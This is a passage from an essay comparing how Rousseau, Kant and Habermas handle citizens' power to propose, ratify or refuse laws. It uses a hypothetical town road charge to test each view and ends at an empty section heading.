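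The plainest texts support Putterman. The dedication and the Ninth Letter both reserve proposals to the government, and *Reforming Democracy* notes that Scott acknowledges the Ninth Letter as the strongest evidence against his own reading. *The Social Contract* also gives Putterman some support. Rousseau lets the lawgiver write laws that only the people can pass. He also says in III.13 that, apart from the assemblies on fixed dates, any meeting of the people that the proper magistrates have not called is unlawful and its acts are void.

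Yet Rousseau never states in *The Social Contract* that only magistrates may propose laws, which is a strange omission if he believed it. In IV.1 he describes a healthy state, where peasants settle public business under an oak tree. The first person to propose a law there only says what everyone has already felt, and Rousseau doesn't require that person to hold office. According to III.14, the government loses all its authority while the people are lawfully assembled, so it is difficult to see how magistrates could rule a citizen's motion out of order. A passage in the Seventh Letter also supports Scott. Rousseau asks there whether it isn't against all reason for the executive to prescribe what the legislature may consider and forbid its members to give their opinions.

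The Genevan texts may not be good evidence of what Rousseau wanted for his ideal republic. Hill (2015), in *Founding and Re-Founding*, distinguishes Rousseau the founder, who holds that no state is legitimate unless the people are sovereign, from Rousseau the cautious adviser to existing states, and reads the *Letters* as the adviser's work. If that is right, we can learn little about his ideal republic from what he concedes to Geneva's councils. Whatmore (2006), in *Rousseau and the Representants*, reads the *Letters* as an attack on both the magistrates' usurpations and the citizens' plans for democratic reform, and calls Rousseau a dedicated enemy of democratic innovation in the city. *Reforming Democracy* concludes instead that he expected ordinary citizens to take an active and routine part in both legislation and government. Rousseau himself claimed in the Sixth Letter that he had modelled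 *The Social Contract* on Geneva's constitution. He had a motive to exaggerate, because he was defending himself against the charge of wanting to destroy all governments, but the claim makes it harder to dismiss the Genevan evidence.

Putterman's revised view of who may propose a law fits the texts better. Rousseau repeatedly let officials propose laws and never said that this stopped citizens from making their own laws. The danger Scott describes is still real, and Rousseau's example of it was Geneva, where the same men proposed the laws, decided whether the citizens met at all, and kept their seats for life.

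The philosopher Joshua Cohen offers a way to reconcile the two. Restricting proposals to the government gives each one an initial review, and the people can dismiss a government that won't propose a law they want. *The Social Contract* does give them this power, at assemblies held on fixed dates. *Reforming Democracy* accepts Cohen's account but argues that it fails to answer those who see the restriction as a limit on sovereignty. Dismissal is also a clumsy way to get a law proposed. A resident who wants the road charge to start at seven instead of six would have to help bring down the government and hope that the next one proposed the change.

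The veto-only role provides even less, since the town's residents have no fixed date on which to meet and no power to dismiss the drafter. Rousseau trusted citizens to accept or refuse laws that others proposed, but those citizens could also replace the proposers.

### The sleeping sovereign

This dispute would matter less if Rousseau meant citizens to vote on very few laws, as the historian Richard Tuck argues in *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016). The title's image comes from Thomas Hobbes, who compared a people that elects a king, and keeps the right to meet again when he dies, to a sleeping monarch. The monarch remains sovereign while others govern in his name. In Tuck's account, Rousseau turned this idea into a theory of democracy for modern states, whose citizens have no time to legislate every day. They decide the fundamental laws and leave the rest to the government.

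Colón-Ríos (2017), in *Rousseau, Theorist of Constituent Power*, reaches a similar conclusion from Rousseau's use of the word "law". Rousseau insists that every law needs the people's direct approval, but also that no people could stay assembled to run its own affairs. These claims are consistent if "law" means roughly what we now call constitutional law, and Rousseau writes that laws are properly only the conditions of civil association. An act regulating the liquor trade or merchant shipping would then be a valid rule but not a law in his sense, and the government could make it without a popular vote.

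The *Letters* partly support this. Rousseau tells the Genevans that their legislative work is finished, and that they should leave war and treaties to their leaders, who know more about such things and have little reason to make bad bargains abroad. But in the Sixth Letter he defines a law as a public and solemn declaration of the general will on a matter of common interest, and many ordinary statutes would fit that definition. He also counts it as part of the Genevans' liberty that they pay only the duties they impose on themselves, and a road charge looks like one of those duties. Even on Tuck's reading, a town that followed Rousseau would be unwise to treat such a charge as routine administration.

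It also matters who calls inactive citizens to assemble. Rousseau describes a process that he thinks destroys all democratic states. The people first do everything themselves, then appoint a few members to carry out their decisions, and these members gradually become a permanent body. People assume that the citizens still will today what they willed yesterday, but the work of carrying out their will must be done anew each day. The officials are therefore always busy while the citizens seldom are, and eventually the officials act on the citizens instead of for them. Rousseau says Geneva's constitution is good only as long as the legislative body is always active.

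That is hard to reconcile with telling the same citizens that their work as legislators is over, and Rousseau's answer is to keep them vigilant in another way. Outside the assembly, he writes, the members of the sovereign "are scattered, but they are not dead". They can't make laws there, but they can always watch how the magistrates apply them, and this is the purpose of the right to complain. Such a people can safely leave a good deal to its government, provided that it can convene itself when it sees something wrong, but in Geneva only the Small Council could convene it.

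### Voting without speaking

Urbinati thinks that both participatory democrats and their critics have misread Rousseau. In her account, his alternative to representative government assigns opinion to delegates, who discuss and draft laws, and will to citizens, who give "direct (but silent)" ratification. She thinks this is closer than people suppose to the theory of the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw democracy as a competition between leaders for votes. She credits Rousseau with a healthy distrust of politics based on opinion, in which a few people speak and the rest listen, but she questions whether his scheme produces full participation or curbs the delegates' influence.

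Urbinati's criticism is serious. If only the drafters discuss a bill, they choose which objections the voters hear, and voters may refuse a good bill or pass a bad one because nobody told them what it would do. *The Social Contract* offers considerable support for her criticism. In II.3 Rousseau imagines well-informed citizens who reach the general will without communicating with one another, and in IV.2 he treats long debates as a sign that private interests are taking over.

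In the *Letters*, though, Rousseau complains that nobody in Geneva's assemblies can propose, discuss or deliberate on anything. In a note he distinguishes three things that he thinks the French confuse: deliberating, which is weighing the arguments for and against; opining, which is stating one's view with reasons; and voting, which comes when only the counting remains. The Small Council had left the citizens only the vote. The magistrates said that so large a body needed order, and Rousseau pointed to the English Parliament, where more than seven hundred members all had the right to speak and business still got done. He adds that in earlier centuries everyone spoke in Geneva's General Council, and that people sometimes shouted but were free. He wanted the Genevans to be able to argue about a bill before they voted on it, even though he would not let them introduce one.

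## Kant's test of whether a people could impose a law on itself

Kant agreed with Rousseau that rightful law comes from the general will, but he didn't think anyone had to count votes to apply that idea. He lived under Prussian kings who made laws without asking their subjects, and he wanted a standard that such a ruler could use. Rousseau's citizens have to ask what the people has decided, but Kant's lawmaker can work out alone what the people could decide.

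In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant's test for any law is whether a people could impose it on itself. He imagines clergymen who swear to keep a fixed creed for ever. He says this pact is void even if the sovereign, parliaments and solemn treaties confirm it, because one age has no right to stop later ones from correcting its errors. A people might accept a fixed order for a short time while it looked for a better one, but not permanently.

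Nine years later, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant made this touchstone part of a theory of the social contract. He says that nobody needs to show that people ever made such a contract, and that they could not have done so. The contract is an idea of reason, but it has practical force because it obliges every legislator to frame laws that a whole people's united will could have produced. A law is unjust if a whole people could not possibly agree to it. If they could agree to it, everyone has a duty to regard the law as just, even when the people would probably refuse it if asked.

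Kant's test breaks sharply with Rousseau. Suppose the town would reject its road charge by 9,000 votes to 1,000. For Rousseau, the charge would not be law. By Kant's test, the vote may show that the charge is unpopular, but not that it is unjust. Nor does a favourable vote make a law just, so a people that voted unanimously for an unjust law would be mistaken.

Kant distrusted people's actual opinions here because he thought they mostly concerned happiness. People disagree about what would make them happy, and they change their minds, so he believed no fixed principle of law could rest on happiness. He thought law should secure each person's freedom as far as it is compatible with everyone else's, and leave people to pursue happiness in their own way. He objected to well-meaning rulers for the same reason, and called a government that looks after its subjects as a father looks after young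 children the greatest despotism imaginable.

### Hereditary privilege and the war tax

Kant's example of an unjust law is one that makes a certain class of subjects hereditary rulers. It isn't obvious why a people couldn't agree to this, since many peoples have tolerated nobles and some have liked them. The jurist Justus Möser raised this objection, and Kant replied in 1798 that the original contract concerns what people ought to agree to, not what they will in fact accept.

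The terms of such a law therefore make consent to it impossible. In a lawful state, each subject can use the law to make the others respect his rights, and they can do the same to him. Being born isn't something a person does, so it can't earn him an exemption. A noble who keeps others out of high office because of their birth coerces them without being open to the same treatment. Their consent can't make this right. Kant holds that nobody can contract away his standing as a person with rights, because the contract would destroy his capacity to make contracts, including that one. The argument still permits inequality of wealth, so a landowner may leave his fields to his children, though not his rank.

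Kant's example of a law that passes his test is a proportional tax on all subjects to pay for a war that many of them consider unnecessary. He says they may not call the tax unjust for that reason, because the war might be unavoidable and the tax indispensable, and it isn't for them to judge. But a whole people could never agree to a tax that fell on some landowners and exempted others of the same class. The people could at least make representations against such a tax, roughly as the Genevans could under their settlement of 1738.

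The test rules out some unfair ways of sharing a burden, but it doesn't settle how heavy the burden should be. A charge of five pounds on every driver passes, and a charge of twenty pounds or no charge at all probably passes too. Someone still has to choose among the laws the test permits, and most of politics consists of such choices.

Kant's test can be hard to apply even to questions of fairness. The law that charges double to anyone who drives into town before six in the morning treats members of a class unequally if the relevant class is all drivers, but not if early drivers are a class of their own. Kant's landowners belong to an obvious class, but he gives no general rule for identifying the relevant one.

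Horn (2025) argues more broadly, in *Kant on the General Will Test and the Categorical Imperative Procedure*, that the test is too vague to exclude even a law giving men political and economic privileges over women. Horn suggests that Kant needed an account of the goods people need to act freely, such as health, education and access to information. Kant left such goods out on purpose, because he wanted a standard that didn't depend on experience. The example of women is a little unfair to the test, because people don't choose their sex any more than their rank, so Kant's argument against hereditary nobles should rule out privileges for men as well. The early-morning charge is a better example for Horn, because being a cleaner isn't fixed at birth and so that argument doesn't apply.

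Kant assigns the test to the legislator. In practice, as Horn points out, this meant a monarch conducting a private thought experiment that nobody else had the authority to check. Capps and Rivers (2024), in *The Postulate of Public Right*, describe Kant's constitution as largely procedural and find that it would let judges review the content of legislation only in rare cases of egregious injustice.

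### The united will of the people

Kant gives his fullest account of law in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), which William Hastie translated in *The Philosophy of Law* (1887). In section 46, Kant says that only the united will of the people can have legislative authority. He argues that it is always possible to wrong another person when making arrangements for him, but nobody can wrong himself by what he decides for himself. So only a will in which "each decides the same thing for all and all for each" is incapable of wronging anyone.

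This argument is about who decides, whereas the test of 1793 was about a law's content. A kind and careful ruler might never impose an unfair law, but he would still be deciding for other people.

Section 46 then gives citizens three attributes. They have civil equality, so no one among the people is their superior in law. They have civil independence, because they support themselves and don't owe their living to another person's choice. They also have lawful freedom, which means obeying only laws to which they have consented. Two years earlier, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant had defined freedom as obeying only laws to which one *could* have consented. Much of the modern dispute about him is over whether he meant anything by leaving out "could".

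The requirement of independence excludes many people. Kant calls those who are fit to vote active citizens and the rest passive citizens. In *Theory and Practice*, a voter has to be an adult man who is his own master and has some property, which may be a trade or skill. Someone who sells a product qualifies, but someone who hires out his labour doesn't. A wig-maker can therefore vote, but not a barber, a shop assistant, a domestic servant or a man who chops another's firewood. The owner of a vast estate gets one vote, like everyone else who qualifies. Kant admits that it is somewhat difficult to define exactly what makes a man his own master. The *Doctrine of Right* keeps the distinction and explicitly lists all women among the passive citizens.

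Passive citizens have the protection of the laws, and the laws must leave anyone able to work his way up to active status. It is easy to see how an apprentice might do this, but Kant doesn't explain how a woman could. In the town, the employed cleaner who drives in before six would have no vote on the charge she has to pay. People who might not pay it themselves would vote on her behalf. Whatever consent Kant requires from active citizens, her consent can only be possible, not actual, because she has no vote.

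Kant says that passive citizens, unlike active ones, have no share in managing and organising the state or in introducing particular laws. Active citizens therefore seem to have more than a right to answer yes or no, although Kant doesn't set out a procedure for them to propose laws.

### Possible or actual consent

On the standard reading, Kant still treats possible consent as enough in 1797. Møller (2025) defends a version of this reading in *Kant and Fichte on Freedom and Citizens' Assent*. Kant continues to describe the original contract as an idea, and he lets the people's legislative power pass to one person, a group or an elected body without concluding that the people has stopped governing itself. Møller also points out that Kant uses *Beistimmung*, which is often translated as "consent", for the agreement involved in judgments of taste as well. Someone who agrees that a rose is beautiful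 doesn't give anybody permission to do anything, and a citizen's assent to a law may likewise be agreement rather than an act that authorises the legislator.

This reading explains how a king can rule in a republican spirit. In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant says that autocratic monarchs have a duty to treat the people according to the laws that a nation of mature understanding would prescribe for itself, even though they don't ask the people for consent. He had already distinguished who holds power from how they use it. A republican government separates making laws from executing them, and a king may come closer to this than an assembly that does both. Kant thought direct democracy was necessarily despotic, because "all" decide about, and if need be against, a person who doesn't agree.

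But Kant calls the monarch's duty provisional. He says rulers must also reform the state over time until the people legislates through its deputies, so he doesn't regard enlightened monarchy as a permanent substitute for representative government.

Møller allows that consulting an imaginary nation of mature understanding lets a ruler set aside prejudices and inequalities that might stop real people from agreeing to a fair law, but warns that it may also lead him to disregard their actual interests and govern them paternalistically. Kant himself condemned such paternalism as despotism. His defence has to be that the ruler is judging only what is right and not what would make people happy, though the two are difficult to separate in the case of a road charge.

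O'Neill (2015), in *Kant and the Social Contract tradition*, raises a more general problem for theories that justify laws by consent. If they rely on actual consent, we explicitly consent to too little and seem to consent tacitly to far too much. If they rely on hypothetical consent, it is unclear why the agreement of idealised, perfectly reasonable people should bind real people, who have never been like that and may not want to be. Philosophers have also proposed many versions of hypothetical consent, and our reasons for choosing between them seem to be more basic than consent.

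O'Neill thinks Kant's standard differs from hypothetical consent because it concerns what people could agree to, not what idealised people would agree to. If perfectly reasonable residents would settle on a charge of exactly five pounds, a theory of hypothetical consent might require that charge. Kant's test would only require the town to avoid charges that some residents could not possibly accept. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, but it makes the residents harder to see as authors of the charge, because they could have accepted many charges and plainly didn't make all of them.

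One response is that the duty to obey does not come from the contract. According to *More than Consent*, an article on the purpose of Kant's social contract, Kant thinks people are obliged to live under common laws independently of any contract. The contract applies only once political institutions exist, and governs how legislators and citizens should reason about them. This reading fits the texts of 1784 and 1793 well, but it is less helpful with section 46, where Kant says that a citizen's freedom consists in obeying laws to which he has consented.

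Republican readings take that sentence literally. According to Gregory (2023), in *Does the Kantian state dominate?*, the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld argues that defenders of possible consent rely mainly on Kant's earlier statements. She argues that Kant's later account of the republic requires the people's actual consent, which they give by voting through representatives.

Kant's discussion of war in the *Doctrine of Right* supports her. He considers a ruler who thinks he may spend his subjects' lives because they have multiplied under his care, much as a farmer may use up his potatoes and poultry. Kant answers that citizens are co-legislating members of the state, so they must freely assent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war. This fits awkwardly with the example of the war tax but doesn't contradict it. A taxpayer can't call a tax unjust merely because he considers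 the war needless, but his deputies should have had a say in whether to fight. Møller replies that Kant concludes only that we must *regard* the people as having voted for war, and a conscientious ruler might do that without holding a vote.

Gregory defends the most demanding reading, on which Kant requires the unanimous agreement of the voting citizens. The argument starts from the idea that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, even if he never uses it, just as a slave with a kind master is unfree. A state that happens to act only for public purposes is like the kind master. If another body holds the state to those purposes, the citizens are subject to that body instead. Gregory adds, following the philosopher Rainer Forst, that even a machine that always willed the public purpose would seem to dominate them.

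Voting doesn't remove the difficulty, because a single vote changes the result only when the others are tied. Gregory compares this to a slave owner who tosses a coin and promises to respect the slave's wishes if the coin lands on its edge. But if each citizen has to agree to a law, the state has no authority over anyone without her consent.

No state could meet this standard for long, and Kant didn't expect it to. He wrote in 1793 that a whole people can't be expected to be unanimous, so a majority has to be enough, or in a large nation a majority of its deputies. But everyone must have accepted majority rule itself by contract. Gregory takes this to be the same original contract. On this reading, anyone who belongs to a state is rationally committed to majority rule, because the state couldn't settle disputes without it. The 4,000 residents who voted against the road charge would therefore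 have consented to the rule that produced it.

This is more believable than Rousseau's claim that the 4,000 had mistaken their own will, but they never actually accepted majority rule. Gregory attributes that acceptance to them because rational citizens would have to give it. Yet Gregory argued earlier that the same sort of consent couldn't make a law legitimate by itself. Gregory replies that actual votes are still necessary, which is true but little comfort to a resident who has lost every vote for twenty years.

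Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a younger philosopher who saw himself as building on Kant, argued in *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796) that citizens' consent must be real rather than imaginary. Every citizen must explicitly agree to the constitution, at a particular time and in a way that others can observe. Kant thought that people who can't avoid affecting one another may force each other to live under common laws, but Fichte thought that only a person's own decision could bind him to live under laws with others, and that anyone who refused was free to live elsewhere. His objection to Kant is a natural one, since somebody else's conclusion that I could have agreed to an arrangement doesn't seem to make me free under it if I never did agree.

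Yet Fichte's citizens consent only to the founding of the state. They then hand both legislative and executive power to their rulers and become, in his words, "only an aggregate of subjects". Møller argues that the demand for unanimity also shaped Fichte's later work. Unanimity is easier to reach among people who are alike, and by 1808 Fichte was proposing a national education that would form the Germans into a single people. Møller takes this as a reason not to read Kant as requiring explicit assent. It is certainly a reason to be wary of unanimity, but it counts for less against ordinary voting, since a majority can pass a law without first making the minority more like itself.

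### Negative resistance

Kant does allow the people one kind of veto. In the *Doctrine of Right*, he says that where a parliament limits the government, the people's deputies may offer "negative resistance" by refusing demands that the government presents as necessary for running the state, such as a demand for money. They may not offer active resistance by forcing the government to take a particular course, because they would then be governing. Kant thought that a parliament ought to refuse sometimes, because if it always gave in, that would be a sure sign that the people were corrupt, their deputies were for sale and the minister was betraying them.

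This is close to ratification power, except that the deputies hold it rather than the citizens. It also works where the Genevans' veto failed, because a government at war soon needs money.

Kant doubted that deputies would use their power to refuse laws. He wrote that they wanted posts in the army, navy and civil service for themselves and their families, and that the minister handed out those posts. For this reason, he regarded the British Parliament's supposed control over the king as largely a pretence.

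When their deputies fail them, citizens can complain in print. Kant calls freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights. He assumes that a ruler means well but, being human, makes mistakes and will want to hear about them. Kant also holds that people must not obey a command to do something directly immoral, but that they may never use force against the government, even if it has become tyrannical.

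His main argument is that no one could judge between a people and its ruler. If the people says that the ruler has broken the original contract and the ruler denies it, neither can decide its own case. A judge above them both would be the real head of state, and the same question would arise about him. Nor can a constitution include a right to its own overthrow, because it would have to set up a second power against the first and then a third to decide between them. Kant notes that the English leaders of 1688 avoided claiming a right to depose James II by pretending that he had abdicated. He also thought that a people can act as one only through its state, so destroying the state leaves only factions, each of which wrongs the others.

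These are serious arguments against writing a right of revolution into law. But Kant resolves the deadlock by leaving the decision to the head of state, who controls enforcement and so becomes the judge in his own case. Rousseau had accused Geneva's Small Council of claiming that power.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant offers a further test, by which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle couldn't survive being made public. He used it against rebels, who have to plot in secret, but it applies to rulers too. He thought an unjust plan would provoke everyone's resistance if people knew of it. Horn objects that under a regime of terror a ruler could announce an unjust law openly and meet no protest, because nobody would dare to speak. A lack of objections is therefore poor evidence of possible consent, as it was of actual consent.

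### Just laws that someone else makes

Suppose that the consultants from the capital draft a fair road charge and a ruler enacts it without asking the residents. On the standard reading, the charge is just, the residents must pay it, and they remain as free as a law can leave them. Their freedom, on this reading, requires neither the power to propose laws nor the power to refuse them. According to a student's notes from his 1784 lectures, Kant said that even a despot's laws could be just if the whole people could have made them. But the consultants, like Rousseau's lawgiver, have no authority of their own, so even a fair bill would bind nobody until the people, or whoever represents them, enacted it.

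If Kleingeld is right, the ruler's charge is incomplete until the people or their deputies have accepted it. A ratifying vote could complete it, because people usually assent to what someone else has proposed. Kant's remarks about active citizens helping to introduce laws suggest a larger role for them, but he says too little about it to settle the matter.

Gregory's reading requires very wide agreement among citizens but surprisingly little action from them. Gregory says that a citizen must agree with the public will but doesn't need effective control over it. If every resident voted for the consultants' bill, that would be enough, even though none of them had written any of it. The power to block the bill would not be enough, since it doesn't require anyone to agree. Fichte's standard is easier to meet after the founding, because citizens who once agreed to the constitution could leave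 every later law to their rulers.

We can also apply Kant's test to the veto-only role by asking whether a people could impose on itself a constitution under which only an outside drafter may ever propose a change. The clergymen's pact was void because it prevented later generations from correcting old mistakes. Residents with a veto could stop new mistakes, but they could undo an old one only if the drafter chose to offer them a repeal. This is less bad than an oath never to change, since the drafter might well offer one. Kant also accepted monarchs who had this kind of control over reform, but only provisionally, as he had accepted a fixed order in 1784 only for a short time and in expectation of a better one.

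## Habermas on public debate as the source of law

Habermas keeps Kant's question of whether a whole people could agree to a law, but doesn't trust one person to answer it. In *Between Facts and Norms* he argues that a law is legitimate only if it comes from a process in which citizens can give reasons, hear other people's reasons and change their minds. Their part in that process makes them authors of the law, whoever writes the text.

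### What Kant and Rousseau leave out

Suppose an honest official has to decide whether everyone in the town could accept a road charge that is twice as high before six in the morning. She pictures a cleaner who drives in at five and concludes that the cleaner could take the bus, not knowing that the first bus leaves at 5:40. The cleaner could have told her, but Kant's test doesn't require the official to ask.

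Habermas (1998) holds that a moral rule is valid if everyone concerned could agree to it, provided they examine it together. Finlayson (2026), in *Habermas's Legacy*, likewise describes moral reasoning in Habermas as something people do together, through argument.

Habermas also thinks that Kant made law too dependent on morality. Ciaran Cronin and Pablo De Greiff, who edited Habermas's *The Inclusion of the Other* (1999), explain that he regards the two as complementary, with neither above the other. Moral duties hold between all beings who can speak and act, and only a guilty conscience enforces them. Laws hold within one state, which has police to enforce them, and legislators can revise them. Legislators also decide many questions that are not moral, such as whether a charge should start at seven or half past seven.

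Rousseau does require citizens to take part, but he relies on the general form of laws to keep them reasonable. Habermas, in *El Estado democrático de Derecho*, the Spanish translation of an essay from 2001, thinks this is not enough. The early-morning charge shows why, since it is general in form but still falls on cleaners and bakers. Republicans in Rousseau's tradition can answer that a people used to living in freedom would not pass such a rule. Habermas replies that they assume what they need to prove, because they take for granted that citizens already hold the liberal values that would make legal limits on the majority unnecessary.

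Habermas therefore gives up the idea that the people assemble and declare a single will. As Flynn explains in *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy*, he sees sovereignty as spread across many debates and procedures, and the democratic process "bears the entire burden of legitimation".

### The discourse principle

Habermas starts from ordinary conversation. Baynes (2026), in *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, gives the example of promising to meet someone at a café at noon. The promise makes sense only if the other person is free to respond for her own reasons. She can accept it and plan her day around it, decline, or ask whether the speaker really means to come. According to Habermas, people who argue in good faith also assume that they are looking for the right answer together and that only the better argument should move them. They often fail to live up to these assumptions,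 but someone who threatens to hit another person for disagreeing is no longer arguing.

Habermas derives the discourse principle from these assumptions. Under this principle, a norm is valid if and only if everyone it might affect could agree to it "as participants in rational discourses". A rational discourse is an argument without threats or bribes.

As the word "could" indicates, Habermas keeps Kant's test of possible consent rather than counting actual votes, but he changes how people find out what everyone could accept. In a passage that Habermas quotes, Frank Michelman, an American constitutional theorist and sympathetic critic, summarised the view as holding that only after democratic debate can anyone hope to get reliably close to the truth about whether a constitutional norm is just. Without that debate, the official's guess about the cleaner might be right, but she would have no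 good grounds for trusting it.

Applied to law, the discourse principle becomes what Habermas calls the principle of democracy. A statute is legitimate only if it can "meet with the assent of all citizens" in a lawmaking process that is both discursive and legally constituted. Because this principle covers "all citizens" rather than "everyone affected", it doesn't require the assent of commuters from the next village, who will pay the town's charge but are not citizens of the town.

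Lawmaking also draws on more kinds of reasons than morality does. Flynn lists pragmatic questions about means, ethical questions about what sort of community the citizens want to be, and moral questions about what is fair to everyone. In the town, citizens might ask how large a charge would reduce traffic, whether they want a quiet centre or a busy one, and whether cleaners should pay double. Some conflicts will remain, such as one between the residents of two streets who each want their own street to lie outside the boundary. In such cases Habermas allows bargaining, provided the procedure is fair to both sides.

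If every citizen actually had to assent, hardly any law would be legitimate. Habermas treats a majority vote as a pause in an argument that the losers may take up again. Good debate supports only a presumption that the result is reasonable, and that presumption can be false. So the 4,000 residents who voted against the road charge can think that the 6,000 got it wrong and keep saying so, whereas Rousseau wanted them to conclude that they were mistaken about their own will. Habermas's account is much easier to believe than Rousseau's, but it gives the losers a weaker kind of authorship. They share in making the charge, despite rejecting it, because they had a fair hearing and may still win the argument. If nobody can bring the charge back to a vote, only the first of these reasons remains.

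### The system of rights

The discourse principle is too abstract to tell a country what laws to have. Habermas gets further by combining it with the legal form, meaning the features that any modern legal order shares. Besides enactment and enforcement, these include a freedom to do whatever the law doesn't forbid without explaining oneself to anyone. He then imagines people who come together voluntarily to found a state, and asks what rights they would have to grant one another in order to regulate their common life legitimately by law of this kind. His answer has five parts:

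1. rights to the greatest possible measure of equal individual freedom;
2. rights that go with being a member of the legal community;
3. rights to legal protection, so that people can enforce their other rights;
4. rights to take part, on equal terms, in making the laws;
5. rights to the living conditions that people need in order to use all the others.

Rights to equal freedom, membership and legal protection make people addressees of law, with rights they can rely on. But the founders want an association that makes its own laws, so they must also recognise one another as authors, which Habermas says they do through the right to take part in lawmaking. Law in the modern sense requires the first three kinds of rights, but those rights would have no definite content without political rights.

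The social rights at the end of the list have a lower status, because Habermas justifies them as a means to private and political freedom. Späth (2022), in *Social Entitlements in Habermas's Discourse Theory of Law*, reports the criticism that this makes a claim to subsistence conditional when it should be unconditional. Späth thinks critics can find an answer in the theory as a whole, which is meant to realise both freedoms together. Even so, it seems odd to base a hungry person's right to food on his need for it to vote.

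Nobody could take these rights to court as they stand, because they are categories that the citizens of each country have to fill in as they learn what they need. Habermas mentions data protection, which people saw a need for only when new information technology created new dangers. The town's charge might raise the same problem, since cameras that read number plates also record who drove where and when. Suppose the residents don't mind the cameras but want the operator to delete the records after a day. If they can only refuse bills, they can keep the cameras out but can't give themselves a right to have the records deleted.

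The philosopher Joshua Cohen has objected that the discourse principle is too thin to produce such a rich set of liberties. He has a point about the first category in particular. Habermas argues that modern societies have no workable substitute for law, and that modern law gives the people subject to it a private space in which they don't have to justify themselves to anyone. He doesn't claim that people have a natural right to be left alone. His argument explains why there must be some private space, but not why it must be as large as possible.

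### Why rights and popular sovereignty need each other

Habermas thinks it is a mistake to rank either individual rights or the will of the people first, because each needs the other. Political philosophers have often felt that they must choose. If rights come first, the people can legislate only within limits they did not set, and if the people's will comes first, they can vote those rights away. Habermas calls a person's legally protected freedom to live as he chooses "private autonomy", and citizens' shared freedom to make their laws "public autonomy".

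Public autonomy needs private autonomy because people who depend on someone else's goodwill can't use their political rights properly. A cleaner whose employer could sack her for speaking at a public meeting will probably stay at home. Kant saw this problem and argued for denying the vote to people in her position, whereas Habermas would give her the protection she needs to speak and vote as an equal.

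Private autonomy in turn needs public autonomy, because what equal freedom requires is not self-evident. People have to settle which differences between them matter, and they will often get this wrong if they leave out those who live with the differences. Habermas's main example is the law on women's equality. Legislators meant special workplace protections to help women, but these protections could also make employers less willing to hire them. He concluded that women themselves had to take part in the debate over which differences should count.

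This gives Habermas a reply to Berlin's point about the liberal-minded despot. The despot's subjects would have the liberties that he thought important, shared out according to his idea of which cases are alike. They might do well under him for years, but when he overlooked something, as the official overlooked the bus timetable, they would have no right to make him reconsider.

Habermas accepts that political rights don't restrict democracy. A rule that gives everyone a vote makes democracy possible, as the rules of chess make chess possible. But he thinks this argument fails for religious liberty or property, which people value whether or not they ever vote, so he needs the longer argument from the legal form to reconcile rights with democracy.

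The longer argument shows that a democracy needs some private rights. It is less useful when a majority wants to narrow a particular right, since each side can claim to be working out what the system of rights requires. Many countries let a constitutional court decide. Habermas says that the best way to review laws depends mostly on practical and historical circumstances, and that his two principles don't yield an ideal solution. This leaves open the question that worried liberals about Rousseau, who provided no court.

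### From a complaint to a law

Habermas's model of lawmaking has two tracks. On one, citizens argue informally in what he calls the public sphere, which includes newspapers, meetings, associations and conversation. On the other, parliaments, courts and government offices make decisions that bind everyone. To see how the tracks connect, suppose the town has an elected council instead of its outside drafter, and the council has already introduced the double charge before six.

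Citizens notice the problem before the town hall does, because its figures show that revenue is up and nobody there starts work at five. Flynn explains that Habermas compares the public sphere to a warning system with sensors throughout society, because people find out what a law does to them in their own lives and can describe it in ordinary language. Here, several cleaners complain to friends. A union branch and a church group hear the same story repeatedly and turn it into a public claim that the town is fining people because there is no bus.

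Then citizens argue about the charge. The local paper prints letters, a baker supports the cleaners, and a resident of the main road replies that engines wake her children at five. Someone suggests an exemption for anybody whose shift starts before the first bus arrives. None of these people has to decide anything, which Habermas considers an advantage because they can take up questions that a council with a full agenda would skip, and try out an idea before anyone is committed to it. But they can't change the charge, so in his terms they have influence but not yet political power.

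Elected representatives then take over. A councillor who has followed the argument, or who fears losing her seat, puts the exemption on the agenda. The council's lawyers draft it, a committee changes the wording, and the council debates it and votes. Unlike the letter-writers, the council's members have to settle on one version and justify it. Citizens make binding decisions in this process only when they elect the council or vote in a referendum.

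Finally, the transport office carries out the new rule by changing its software and stopping the fines. The office does this with what Habermas calls administrative power, which it may use only as the law allows. He describes law as a "transformer" because it turns a complaint in everyday language into an instruction that the office can follow and that the company running the cameras must account for in its budget.

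Reasons must move from citizens to the institutions that decide. Baynes stresses that the reverse doesn't count, and neither does a public opinion that powerful interests have produced. If the town hall had settled on the double charge in private and then paid for a campaign to make people like it, the council's vote might look exactly the same, but citizens' views would have resulted from the policy instead of leading to it.

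### Communicative power

Habermas calls what citizens contribute "communicative power", an idea he took from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. The sociologist Max Weber had defined power as the chance of getting one's way against opposition, but Arendt thought that power arises when people act together and disappears when they disperse. Habermas adds that they must have reached their shared conviction through unforced argument. Such a conviction motivates people, so officials who ignore it risk acting without anyone's support. Habermas contrasts communicative power with social power, the ability of privileged groups to push their interests through. He thinks a constitution should keep social power from steering the administration.

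Habermas is less clear about who has communicative power. Flynn finds two incompatible accounts in the book. In some passages, communicative power arises wherever citizens reach a shared political conviction, so the cleaners and their allies already have some. In others, citizens have only influence, which becomes communicative power once it passes through parliamentary debate into law. Habermas also writes that communicative power arises from contact between legislatures and an active public.

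The difference matters for authorship. If the power arises among citizens, the council is working with something they made, and it is natural to call them its authors when it becomes an exemption. If it arises only in the council chamber, they look more like a source the council consulted. Flynn wants a reading that keeps the theory's radical democratic aims, which favours tracing the power to citizens. But Habermas had a reason for the more restrictive passages. A crowd outside the town hall may sincerely believe it speaks for everyone, but it has no right to legislate.

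Some readers were disappointed for that reason. Bohman, in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, remarks that many of Habermas's faithful readers might be surprised that he builds democratic principles into an account of existing legal institutions instead of defending participatory democracy directly. The model is also demanding for citizens, who have to argue to convince others and be open to being convinced themselves. Flynn observes that people in modern democracies more often behave as clients or consumers of the state.

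### Two ways of saying no

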